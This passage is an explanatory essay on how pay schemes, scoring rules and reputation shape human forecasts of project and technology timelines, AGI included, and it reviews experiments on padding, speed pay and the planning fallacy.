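# How financial and reputational incentives shape expert forecasts of technological timelines

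## What a timeline forecast is and how forecasters are rewarded

A timeline forecast is a statement of when something will happen. It may give a date (the reactor will run in 2031), a duration (the software will take six months) or a probability for each date. Contractors make such forecasts about their projects, and scientists and investors make them about technologies. In arguments over artificial intelligence, "timelines" usually means forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters often stand to gain or lose by their forecasts. Some receive a fee or a bonus, some compete for a place on a leaderboard, and some own shares in the company whose product they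 are forecasting. Economists, psychologists and statisticians have studied whether such rewards make forecast dates earlier, later or more accurate.

### Dates, ranges and probabilities

Two people can give different forecasts of the same thing without disagreeing. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, imagine a record of 1,000 drives to work. The most common driving time is about 30 minutes, but only about 30% of the drives take that long or less. Half take about 37 minutes or less, and a driver who wants to be 90% sure of arriving on time has to allow 55. Each figure is a fair answer to "how long does it take?". They differ because a drive can exceed the usual time by much more than it can fall short of it.

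In practice, people leave out the probability. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study in which software developers estimated how long a programming task would take and then explained what their estimates meant. Of the developers, 37% had assumed that nothing unexpected would go wrong, 27% had given the most likely outcome, 5% the median, and 9% a cautious figure that would very probably suffice. The other 22% did not know. An estimate made on the assumption that nothing unexpected will go wrong will usually be too short, even when the forecaster has no incentive to underestimate.

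Forecasts of distant technologies depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. They add that even for a single definition, the framing of the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. To show that a reward moved a forecast by a few years, a study therefore has to compare answers to the same question, worded the same way.

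A forecaster can also give the probability that something will happen by a fixed date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for the probability that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The median answer was 60%; a quarter of the experts answered above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

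That question concerned what Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, call a time-varying event, meaning one that can happen on any day. A forecast that such an event will happen by a deadline can turn out right early, but it can't turn out wrong until the deadline passes. With an election, by contrast, everyone knows in advance when the answer will come.

### Own work and outside events

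People who estimate how long their own work will take can often make the estimate come true, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a bet on the length of one's own commute. A driver who says 60 minutes can go slowly, stop for petrol and look for the perfect parking spot, which they call work stretching. A driver who says 25 can speed and park illegally, which they call work shrinking.

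They also describe a company that introduced a bonus for project leaders whose time estimates proved accurate. Over the following year, accuracy improved greatly but productivity fell. The managers had raised their estimates to figures they were almost certain not to exceed, then used the spare time for extra testing, training and documentation. The company soon dropped the bonus. This is one anecdote, but it shows why a record of accurate estimates about one's own work is weak evidence of foresight.

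Someone who forecasts a volcanic eruption cannot influence when it happens, but many technology forecasters have some influence over the dates they predict. A chief executive who announces a launch year cannot guarantee it, but can move staff and money toward it. An outsider's forecast may attract investment that brings the date closer if enough people believe it.

### Signed error, absolute error and "optimism"

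Suppose three forecasters predict that a technology will arrive in 2027, 2033 and 2029, and it arrives in 2030. The signed error is the forecast date minus the actual date, so their errors are −3, +3 and −1 years. A negative error means the forecast was too early. The absolute error ignores the sign, so their absolute errors are 3, 3 and 1 years.

The first two forecasters each missed by three years in opposite directions, so their average signed error is zero. The third leans early but is the most accurate. A reward can improve accuracy while worsening bias, or the reverse, so a study that reports only the size of errors cannot show whether incentives push dates forward.

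Researchers who study time estimates call a forecast optimistic if its date is too early and pessimistic if its date is too late. They judge this against the outcome or, before the outcome is known, against the evidence. The terms don't describe whether the event is welcome, so a person who dreads a technology and expects it too soon has made an optimistic forecast.

Forecasters can give dates that are too early without being optimistic by temperament. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen list ignorance, miscalculation, bad luck and selection among the other causes of underestimates. In their example of selection, ten painters bid for a job, and their time estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. A householder who takes the lowest price among the competent bidders will tend to hire someone who underestimated, though the painters as a group have no bias. A newspaper that quotes only the earliest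 date it hears would likewise tend to publish one that is too early.

### The reward schemes

Eight arrangements recur in the research and in practice, often in combination.

- A flat fee is the same whatever the forecast or the outcome. The RAND Forecasting Initiative offers its professional forecasters an equal monthly rate for ten hours' work, though it recruits them partly on past accuracy. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers $200 for six months in which a member completes at least 80% of the surveys. Such a fee gives no reason to shade a forecast and little reason to work hard on one.
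- Speed pay rewards finishing early, whatever the person forecast. In a laboratory experiment by Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022), in *Hidden inefficiency*, the speed reward in Australian dollars was 3,000 divided by the number of seconds a participant took, so five minutes earned $10 and ten minutes $5.
- Accuracy pay grows as the forecast comes closer to the outcome. The same experiment paid $20 minus 10 cents for every second between the estimated and the actual time, down to a floor of zero. It used absolute error, so an estimate one minute too short and an estimate one minute too long both earned $14.
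- Speed and accuracy pay can apply together. A participant who estimated 300 seconds and took 360 would earn $14 for accuracy and $8.33 for speed. Beyond 173 seconds of work, each further second cost less than 10 cents in speed pay, so hitting the estimate mattered more than hurrying.
- A prize for the best few depends on rank. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title "superforecaster" and paid their travel to a conference. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that contests of this sort are far more common outside laboratories than payment by score, and that a forecaster who cares only about winning can gain by reporting a more extreme probability than they believe.
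- Platform points are a public tally of accuracy. The forecasting site Metaculus awards them by a formula that uses the logarithm of the stated probability. It does so soon after the outcome is settled, a timing that can favour early dates if forecasters prefer early rewards.
- Named reputation is what a forecaster gains or loses in standing, career or audience when a forecast carries their name. It need not track accuracy. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe software professionals who compared four developers' estimates of one job: 1,020 hours, 1,000 hours, 900 to 1,100 hours, and 500 to 1,500 hours. The last was the most likely to prove correct, and 55% ranked its author the least competent. At least 70% put the author of the narrower range first for both competence and trustworthiness.
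- Equity rewards a shareholder when the company's value rises, which may follow from the event itself or merely from other people's expecting it. Nobody designs it as payment for forecasting, yet it can reach anyone who forecasts their own company's technology. An insider is a person who works for, or holds equity in, the organisation whose technology is in question. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

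### Paying for an honest probability

Paying for accuracy is straightforward when the forecast is a number of seconds. Probabilities are harder, because no single outcome shows whether "70%" was right. One formula, the linear score, pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reporting 100% raises the expected score to 0.70, so the formula rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists the linear score among rules that are still commonly used although they fail to reward honesty.

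A proper scoring rule avoids the problem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report earns more, on average, than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. In the version that Witkowski and colleagues use, the forecaster reports a probability *r* and receives 1 − (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A higher score is better. (Many writers leave out the "1 −" and treat the squared error as a penalty, which changes nothing about the incentive.)

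Take the same forecaster, with a true belief of 70%:

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 | 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 |
| 90% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 |

The bolder report scores 0.08 higher if the event happens and 0.32 lower if it doesn't, and a 30% chance of that loss outweighs a 70% chance of the gain. The result holds for any belief. If *p* is the forecaster's true belief and *r* is the report, the expected score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when the report equals the belief.

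Under the same expression, a forecaster who believes 70% incurs a penalty of 0.04 for reporting 90% but only 0.0004 for reporting 72%. Even a small gain elsewhere, for example from a stake in the outcome, may therefore make it worthwhile to misreport slightly.

Propriety also assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) analyses a model in which publishing a forecast changes the event's probability. Under the quadratic score, forecasters in this model do best to report a higher probability than they believe if they think the event more likely than not, and a lower one if they think it less likely than not. Even a well-designed score can therefore reward people for misreporting their beliefs when they forecast their own projects.

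The continuous ranked probability score extends the quadratic score to a whole distribution of dates. For each possible date, it compares the stated probability that the event will have happened by then with 1 if it has happened and 0 if it has not, then adds up the squared differences. Gneiting and Raftery show that forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, and that the score for naming a single date with certainty is the absolute error, the gap between that date and the actual one.

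### What people say and what they believe

A reward can change what forecasters report or what they believe. Suppose an employee of a company says that its machine will be ready in 2028. The employee may privately expect 2035 but say 2028 because the earlier date pleases investors, which is strategic misreporting. Or years of hoping alongside hopeful colleagues may have led the employee to expect 2028, which is motivated belief. The employee may also know more than outsiders do, and 2028 may be a sound forecast.

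Hedging is a form of strategic misreporting. A forecaster who hedges knowingly reports a figure that differs from their real estimate, so that the payment for the forecast will offset a loss elsewhere, as insurance would.

Rewards can also improve forecasters' beliefs. Hoga and Lehmann point out that a good scheme would ideally lead forecasters to do more research, and what they learn is a good reason to change their expectations.

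These cases are hard to tell apart because, as Hoga and Lehmann put it, nobody can observe a forecaster's true expectation. The problem arises even in simple experiments. When people paid for accuracy give longer estimates of their own tasks, the pay may have corrected a tendency to underestimate, which is how Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald interpreted such a result in 1997. Lorko and colleagues proposed instead that people deliberately pad their estimates and then work slowly enough to match them. To look for signs of this, they gave participants an on-screen tool for checking the elapsed time and recorded how often each one used it.

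Motivated belief leaves no comparable sign, because a person who sincerely expects a technology to arrive in 2028 has no different private forecast to conceal. A proper scoring rule gives that person an incentive to keep reporting 2028 until the evidence changes their mind.

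## Four views of what incentives do to timeline forecasts

Researchers disagree about how much rewards matter to timeline forecasts. Some think forecasters are careless because they aren't rewarded for being right. Others think forecasters give the date that brings rewards instead of the one they believe. Psychologists who study motivated belief argue that rewards change what forecasters believe as well as what they report. Other researchers think incentives explain little and that most errors come from ignoring how long similar things took. Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification.

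### Missing stakes

Since at least 1990, the economist Robin Hanson has argued for paying people to be right. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that universities reward academics mainly for telling a good story. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, regardless of how the idea fares later. He made an exception for the most experimental fields, where direct, frequent feedback lets people who are usually right earn a reputation for it. Forecasts of distant technologies get very little such feedback.

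Hanson's remedy, in *Idea Futures*, is a betting market where traders use coupons to bet on questions such as when people will be able to live in space and when AIs will compete for their jobs. For example, a coupon might be worth $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020. If it trades at 23 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 23%. Someone who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 17 cents on each coupon, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Because bets on technology can take a long time to settle, Hanson has a bank pay interest on the stakes, and traders can sell as soon as opinion moves their way.

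Money may not be essential to improving forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran forecasting tournaments, said on Edge that people in high-stakes policy debates care less about accuracy than about defending their past positions, promoting themselves and showing loyalty to their side. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends public competitions that reveal who makes the more accurate probability estimates. The summary of Tetlock's talk *Superforecasting* (2015) opens with "All it takes to improve forecasting is KEEP SCORE". According to Good Authority, tournament entrants with strong political views moderated them once the organisers graded only accuracy. But those entrants had chosen to compete, and pundits who would rather not be scored might react differently.

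Scores and bets also help an audience decide whom to listen to. Bryan Caplan, another economist, argued on Econlib (2017) that nobody has time to hear every commentator, so people should rank them by accuracy and start by ignoring those who refuse to bet. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, offered a bet to anyone who expects advanced AI much sooner than the median surveyed expert does.

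An ordinary bet gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which is a problem if the forecaster can influence it. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Mother Jones quotes in *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, suggested that a newspaper bet part of its forecaster's salary at the forecaster's own odds, choose the side at random and reveal it only afterwards. The forecaster then has no reason to prefer either outcome. Suppose the bet is a single $1 coupon, bought or sold at the forecaster's stated probability. The average gain is zero whatever the forecaster reports, because the two sides cancel, but the average squared gain or loss is smallest when the report is honest, by the same algebra as the quadratic score. The scheme therefore gives forecasters a reason to report honestly only if they dislike risk.

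Experiments on paying people for better performance have had mixed results. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied performance pay. Higher pay most often left average performance unchanged but reduced its spread. It often helped in judgement tasks where extra effort improves performance. They found no replicated study in which raising the stakes alone eliminated violations of rationality. Whether paying for accuracy improves timeline forecasts therefore depends on whether bad forecasts result from too little effort.

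### Strategic reporting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks the people who forecast them often have a more accurate estimate in mind than the one they publish. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls this strategic misrepresentation, another name for strategic misreporting. Promoters need approval, and funders approve a low cost and a short schedule more readily than realistic ones. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

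Flyvbjerg also argues that honest mistakes should shrink as forecasters learn from them, yet cost overruns stayed high for 70 years. He reported in the construction magazine ENR that political explanations fitted his group's project data better than technical, economic or psychological ones.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, and Dan Lovallo disputed that inference in a 2003 exchange in *Harvard Business Review*. They replied that Flyvbjerg was assuming experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes, which they saw several reasons to doubt. Their objection is reasonable, since planners who never look at past projects would also be expected to make errors in the same direction for decades. The interviews are harder to explain this way. One traffic forecaster told Flyvbjerg's group that ministers pressure their advisers, who pressure the consultants,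 until the forecasts get "talked up".

After further discussion, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that honest error dominates when stakes are low and nobody is applying pressure, as in most laboratory experiments. They thought deliberate distortion was likely to dominate when a minister or chief executive must have the project, though honest error would still be present. If they are right, a laboratory study that finds only honest mistakes is weak evidence about what happens when billions of dollars depend on a date.

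Critics of AI companies make a similar argument. In a news report by Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, the computer scientist Kristian Kersting says that AI businesses have made big investments that "have to pay off". Kersting adds that when executives warn of the danger of their own technology, they make the public dependent on them. An executive whose investors are counting on AGI would find it hard to announce that it is decades away. But those investors stand to lose money if the forecast date is wrong, so they have reason to check it, though this check is weaker for a date ten years off than for one next year.

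### Motivated belief

An executive who names an early date may also believe it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how wanting a conclusion leads people to hold it in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People with accuracy goals, who want the right answer whatever it is, use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with directional goals, who want a particular answer, use the methods most likely to produce it.

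In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that the search is one-sided, and assemble a case that would persuade a neutral observer. If they can't build a plausible case, they give the conclusion up. In one study Kunda cites, experimenters led mostly extraverted students to think that introversion helps people succeed academically. The students then rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts.

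Applied to timelines, this would mean that an engineer who hopes for a machine soon can drift from a forecast of 2035 to 2031 more easily than to next year, and can drift further when the evidence is vaguer.

Kunda's review also suggests why paying for accuracy might come too late. In experiments by Tetlock in the 1980s, people who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the information. Telling them after they had seen it, but before they gave their judgement, made no difference. An engineer who has worked in a field for ten years has already absorbed most of the evidence by the time anyone offers a prize for an accurate date. Applying Tetlock's result to such prizes is a guess, however, because his participants had no preferred answer and were motivated by the prospect of explaining themselves rather than by money.

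People can hold both kinds of goal at once, as a paid forecaster with shares in the company would. Kunda found only one study designed to detect bias in that situation, and it concerned raising the drinking age to 21. People to whom the issue mattered more thought harder about the arguments on both sides, but a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing arguments were hostile. They also held more extreme views to begin with, so Kunda treated the result as only suggestive.

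Sceptics argued in the 1970s that apparent wishful thinking might be ordinary inference from different prior beliefs. Kunda's best reply cites experiments in which people argued against their own opinion and then shifted toward the position they had argued. The shift disappeared if they had taken a tranquilliser, which is hard to explain if emotion plays no part. Kunda was more cautious about the claim that people search their memories one-sidedly, calling the case for it "by no means ironclad".

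### Errors that incentives do not explain

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction*. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have missed many earlier schedules. They accepted that wishful thinking is sometimes to blame, but wrote that the error often occurs even when underestimating carries a penalty.

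Their explanation is that planners take an internal approach, in which they think through the parts of this project and ignore how similar projects turned out. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather or other disruptions. Suppose there are ten possible disruptions, each with an independent 5% chance of happening. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but people don't intuitively combine small risks this way. Adding some slack doesn't help much, because planners start from their original estimate and stay too close to it. Kahneman and Tversky recommend an external approach, which starts by asking how long such projects usually take.

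Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, suggest three reasons why people don't consult their own past when predicting how long a task will take: planning turns attention to the future, it is hard to say which past tasks are similar, and people explain away old delays. In their example, an academic who never finishes the work taken home on a Friday blames a visit from the in-laws, and expects to finish this weekend because the in-laws are away.

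The external approach is harder to apply to new technologies. Kahneman and Tversky's example of a question with almost no past cases is when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found. They suggest comparing a different quantity. Forecasters can't usefully average the arrival dates of unlike inventions, but they can ask by what percentage past development projects overran.

When comparable past cases do exist, the forecast should fall between their average and the expert's impression, and closer to the average the less reliably such impressions have predicted outcomes. If comparable machines took 12 years on average and an expert's impression is that a new one will take 4, the best forecast is 12 years if past impressions were worthless as a guide and 4 if they were perfect. This method doesn't depend on pay, though pay might motivate someone to look up the average.

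Early dates can also arise without any reward, either from loose wording, which Sarma and colleagues found in surveys about AI, or from who joins a field. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work at the companies building on them. If so, a company's staff could give early dates even if working there had changed nobody's mind.

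### Predictions under each reward

The table gives the forecasts one would expect under four of the reward schemes if each view were a complete explanation. Some entries extend the original work, since neither Kunda nor Kahneman and Tversky were writing about particular pay schemes. Speed pay applies only to people forecasting their own work.

| View | Flat pay | Speed pay | Accuracy pay | Public reputation |
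|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stakes | Careless dates, with large errors | Faster work, equally careless dates | Smaller absolute error | More accuracy if someone keeps score |
| Strategic reporting | Honest dates, unless a date also wins funds or approval | Honest dates, because the reward ignores the forecast | Dates nearer to private belief, if the pay outweighs the gain from misreporting | Whatever date the audience rewards |
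| Motivated belief | Dates that lean toward the forecaster's hopes | Earlier dates, because people want to think they will be quick | More careful reasoning, much the same lean | Sincere attachment to the published date |
| Incentives secondary | Dates too early for one's own projects | The same early dates, with smaller misses if people work faster | Little change unless forecasters look up past cases | Little change |

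### Where the views conflict

Paying forecasters for accuracy could shrink their errors without moving the average date, if unpaid forecasters are merely careless and miss in both directions. If the average date also moves, the forecasters were either deliberately misreporting or making a one-sided mistake that effort could correct. Offering the payment only after forecasters have studied all the evidence might separate deliberate misreporting from sincere bias. Those who knowingly misreport can still switch to the better estimate they already have, while those who have convinced themselves of a date have no better estimate to report.

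Concern for reputation could push forecast dates earlier or later. Flyvbjerg's promoters look good by promising early completion. Hanson's example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Hanson suspects that some of Wegener's colleagues found the theory plausible but thought saying so would hurt their careers. That concern would have pulled them toward the accepted opinion, and the accepted date for a technology may be early or late. Tetlock's pundits, who depend on a community of fellow believers, would lean toward whatever date that community favours.

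Insiders could give early dates because they are rewarded for it, because people who already expect early dates become insiders, or because insiders know more. If rewards are responsible, a person's dates should become earlier after they receive shares and later after they sell them. If selection is responsible, the person should have held the same early date before joining. If insiders know more, their dates should turn out to be more accurate than outsiders'. Someone who joins a company because they expect AGI soon will usually also receive shares and see unpublished results, so a single survey comparing insiders with outsiders can't separate the three explanations.

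## Experiments that pay for speed, accuracy or both in estimating one's own work

People who join a company, buy its shares or enter a forecasting contest may differ from other people before they receive any reward. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning rewards at random. They usually ask people to estimate how long a short task will take them and then have them do it, so the outcome is known within minutes. This design has the same weakness that undermined the bonus for project leaders, which is that people who set their own pace can make their estimates come true.

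### The letter-checking experiment

Lorko and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments at a business school in Sydney and published it in a journal in 2023. They recruited 206 people, mostly students, and dropped eight who kept misunderstanding what they had to estimate, leaving 198. Participants worked through five on-screen tables of 100 cells each, ticking every cell that held the letter S rather than the digit 5. The software rejected a table until it was completely right, so everyone produced the same work and only the time varied.

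Participants practised on one table, without learning how long it had taken. They then estimated their time for five tables, completed them, and saw their estimate, their actual time and their earnings. They repeated this twice. A button on the screen showed the elapsed time.

Two groups of 41 people each kept one pay scheme in every round. One group received a flat AUD 20, and the other received AUD 10 plus speed pay (AUD 3,000 divided by the seconds taken). The remaining 116 people always had accuracy pay (AUD 20 minus 10 cents per second of error). Of these, 59 also had speed pay in the second round, and 57 had it in the first and third. The table groups the results by pay scheme. Each pair of figures gives the mean estimate, then the mean actual time, in seconds.

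| Pay | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean absolute error, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 523 / 355 | 411 / 339 | 373 / 319 | 71 |
| Speed | 268 / 309 | 291 / 314 | 277 / 286 | 58 |
| Accuracy | 421 / 381 | 347 / 336 | 329 / 343 | 25 |
| Speed and accuracy | 294 / 351 | 315 / 318 | 318 / 312 | 42 |

The flat-fee group put little thought into estimating. They spent an average of 21 seconds on their first estimate, compared with about 50 seconds for people paid for accuracy, and they expected to need almost 50% more time than they did. Carelessness alone should have led to similar errors in both directions, but their average estimate was too high in every round.

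Lorko and colleagues pooled all 594 estimates in a regression to separate the effect of each kind of pay from age, practice speed and other differences between people. Paying for speed cut estimates by 97 seconds and working times by 30 seconds. Paying for accuracy cut absolute error by 41 seconds and lengthened the work by 25 seconds, but had no clear effect on the estimates.

The 97-second figure combines two comparisons. Averaged over the three rounds, people with speed pay alone gave estimates about 157 seconds lower than the flat-fee group. Among people who had accuracy pay, adding speed pay lowered estimates by only about 57 seconds. The flat-fee group's careless overestimates account for much of the difference. Speed pay also reduced absolute error by 25 seconds, because it replaced large overestimates with smaller underestimates.

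People paid only for speed made first estimates that were 41 seconds too short on average. The shortfall shrank to 23 seconds and then to 9 as they saw their actual times. Their earnings didn't depend on the estimate, so wishful thinking is a more plausible explanation than strategic misreporting.

### Padding and waiting

Lorko and colleagues concluded that people paid only for accurate estimates deliberately inflated them. Their main evidence comes from the 116 people who were paid for accuracy in every round. In rounds when these people were not also paid for speed, their estimates were 51 seconds higher and they took 24 seconds longer to do the work, but their absolute errors were about the same.

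Either kind of pay could have caused that gap. Accuracy pay may have raised estimates, or speed pay may have lowered them, as it seems to have done in the speed-only group. A comparison with the flat fee should isolate the effect of accuracy pay, which lowered estimates by 16 seconds, too little to distinguish from zero. Lorko and colleagues reply that the flat-fee group is a poor baseline because it wasn't rewarded for estimating carefully, and they are probably right. But that leaves no group that estimated carefully and had no reason to pad, so the experiment doesn't measure padding directly.

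The evidence that people waited is much stronger. Accuracy pay added 25 seconds to the work, 22 of them on the fifth and last table, where waiting is safest because nothing can go wrong afterwards. People with accuracy pay alone spent 30 to 38 seconds longer on the last table than on an average earlier one, while the difference was under ten seconds for people with a flat fee or speed pay alone. The accuracy group did the first four tables at least as fast as the flat-fee group. They also pressed the time button five or six times a round, while people without accuracy pay rarely pressed it.

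One participant said they knew the tables would take about six minutes but estimated eight when only accuracy counted and seven when speed counted too. Another regretted giving an honest first estimate and wished they had estimated high and finished slowly. A few realized they could do this but chose not to, presumably because they thought it dishonest, and others worked at their own pace.

The pay formulas make waiting attractive. Suppose a participant can finish in 300 seconds if all goes well, but would take 360 if they missed a letter and had to recheck a whole table. All amounts are in Australian dollars.

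| What the participant does | Accuracy pay | Speed pay | Total if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates 300, finishes at 300 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Estimates 400, waits until 400 | 20.00 | 7.50 | 27.50 |
| Estimates 300, hits the snag, finishes at 360 | 14.00 | 8.33 | 22.33 |
| Estimates 360, finishes or waits until 360 | 20.00 | 8.33 | 28.33 |

A participant paid only for accuracy loses no money by padding the estimate from 300 to 400 seconds and then waiting. The participant doesn't lose free time either, because nobody could leave the laboratory until everyone had finished. When speed is also paid for, the same padding costs $2.50.

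Padding also insures against a snag, even when speed pay applies. Someone who estimates 360 gives up $1.67 if the work goes smoothly and gains $6 if the snag occurs, so the longer estimate pays more on average when the chance of a snag exceeds about 22%. Near 300 seconds, each extra second of padding costs about 3.3 cents in speed pay if the work goes smoothly and saves 10 cents if it overruns. To earn the most, a participant should therefore pad until the chance of overrunning falls to about one in four, or to zero with accuracy pay alone. Neither scheme rewards people for giving the time they are as likely to beat as to miss. Consistent with this, people with both kinds of pay also slowed down on the last table, though by less.

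Paying participants for accurate estimates reduced absolute error partly because they could watch the clock and delay finishing until the time they had predicted. A manager with a bonus for hitting a launch date can do the same, and usually has more freedom to delay.

Lorko and colleagues point to similar padding outside the laboratory. Airlines have lengthened their published flight times, and restaurant hostesses and telephone helplines overstate waiting times because customers dislike waiting longer than promised more than they enjoy waiting less. In their experiment, they charged the same 10 cents for each second of error, early or late, and they expect that a heavier charge for lateness, which is common in business, would produce more padding. Paying for speed has worked better in at least one real setting. In a study they cite of Californian highway contracts, contractors with a bonus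 for early completion finished sooner without any loss of quality.

### Tax returns, anagrams and origami

The letter-checking experiment was partly a test of an older one in *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions* (Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald, 1997), which reports two studies. The first looked at taxpayers, some of whom expected a refund and so had a reason to file early. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) reproduces the median dates. People expecting a refund predicted that they would file 27.6 days before the deadline and filed 15.2 days before it. The others predicted 16.9 days and filed 12.9 days before it. The refund group had predicted filing almost eleven days earlier than the others but filed only about two days earlier, and its error was three times as large.

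The tax refund study is the most realistic of these studies because the taxpayers' own money was at stake and the delay lasted weeks. But refunds were not randomly assigned, so people who expect them may differ from those who don't in income, in the complexity of their returns or in how carefully they plan.

In the second study, students made small words out of the letters of longer ones. After timed practice, they predicted how long the next set would take. The experimenters offered some students $2 for finishing a minute faster than in practice and $4 for finishing two minutes faster. They offered others $2 for a prediction within a minute of the actual time and $4 for one within 30 seconds. On average, students offered the speed prize underestimated their time by 1.37 minutes, those offered the accuracy prize overestimated it by 1.11 minutes, and those offered no prize underestimated it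 by 0.27 minutes. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald took this to mean that speed prizes increase optimism and accuracy prizes reduce it.

A master's thesis, MacDonald's *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (1995), seems to report the same research more fully. It describes two anagram studies. The figures for one half of the second study match the published ones to within a hundredth of a minute, so the 60 students are almost certainly the same people. The results were different in the other half and in the earlier study. The table gives errors in minutes, and a negative number means that people predicted too short a time.

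| Prize | First study (12 people per group) | Second study, students who knew their practice times (15 per group) | Second study, students who did not (15 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.67 | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| Speed | −0.41 | −1.36 | −0.34 |
| Accuracy | −2.29 | +1.11 | −1.63 |
| Both | −1.62 | +0.30 | −0.70 |

In the first study, the accuracy prize went with the worst underestimates. MacDonald had promised $25 each to the three people with the most accurate predictions, and $25 each to the three fastest finishers. The accuracy groups' predictions did not differ reliably from the others', but these students took longer over the work, 7.85 minutes on average against 5.58 for students without an accuracy prize. MacDonald suggested that they felt less pressure to hurry. (An extra group competed to name the shortest time they could then meet, much as contractors bid for a job. Its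 results resembled those of the group with both prizes.)

The speed prize had little effect in that study, probably because everyone was already hurrying. An experimenter sat beside each student with a stopwatch, and students without the prize rated the importance of finishing quickly almost as high as students with it did.

In the second study, the prizes MacDonald offered, the $2 and $4 described above, didn't depend on how other students did. Students with an accuracy prize were told they would have to justify their predictions. Half of the 120 students learned their practice times. Among them, students with a speed prize predicted 4.95 minutes on average, compared with 7.69 for those without one, and students with an accuracy prize gave longer predictions than the rest. These differences disappeared among the students who didn't know their times. The accuracy prize did not significantly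 reduce absolute error in either half. Among students who knew their times, it shifted predictions from too short to too long. Among those who didn't, students with only an accuracy prize underestimated by more than students with no prize.

After the task in the second study, MacDonald also asked students to write down what they had thought about when predicting. Their answers are relevant to the theory of motivated belief, in which people look for reasons to reach the conclusion they want. Reasons for discounting past times made up 29% of the thoughts of students offered a prize for speed, compared with 13% for the others. Students offered the speed prize also thought less about what might slow them down. Those offered a prize for accuracy were more likely to work out an average of their past times, which is close to the external approach that Kahneman and Tversky recommended. However, the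 students were recalling their thoughts, and MacDonald found no such differences in the first study, where students thought aloud while predicting.

The clearest case of a speed reward that changed people's predictions but not their actual times is an origami experiment that Byram published in 1997. Brunnermeier and colleagues reproduce its results. People looked at folding instructions, predicted how long they would take and then folded. Byram paid 34 of them a flat $3. The other 32 could earn $4, $2 or $1 depending on how their speed ranked against a comparison group. Those offered the speed reward predicted an average of 6.7 minutes, about a third less than the 10.1 minutes predicted by the flat-fee group. Both groups took 9.8 minutes on average.

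Byram found something similar without financial incentives. In work that MacDonald describes, people estimated how long a task would take before they knew whether they would have to do it, then estimated again when they came to the laboratory. Their second estimates were shorter and less accurate. Byram thought that people facing a long, dull job wanted to believe it would soon be over.

### A theory of pleasant underestimates

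Brunnermeier and colleagues turned that idea into an economic model. A person has work to do today and more tomorrow, and dislikes a heavy day much more than a light one. The person also feels better today if they expect tomorrow to be easy. A little optimism therefore brings immediate comfort, and the harm from dividing the work badly is small at first.

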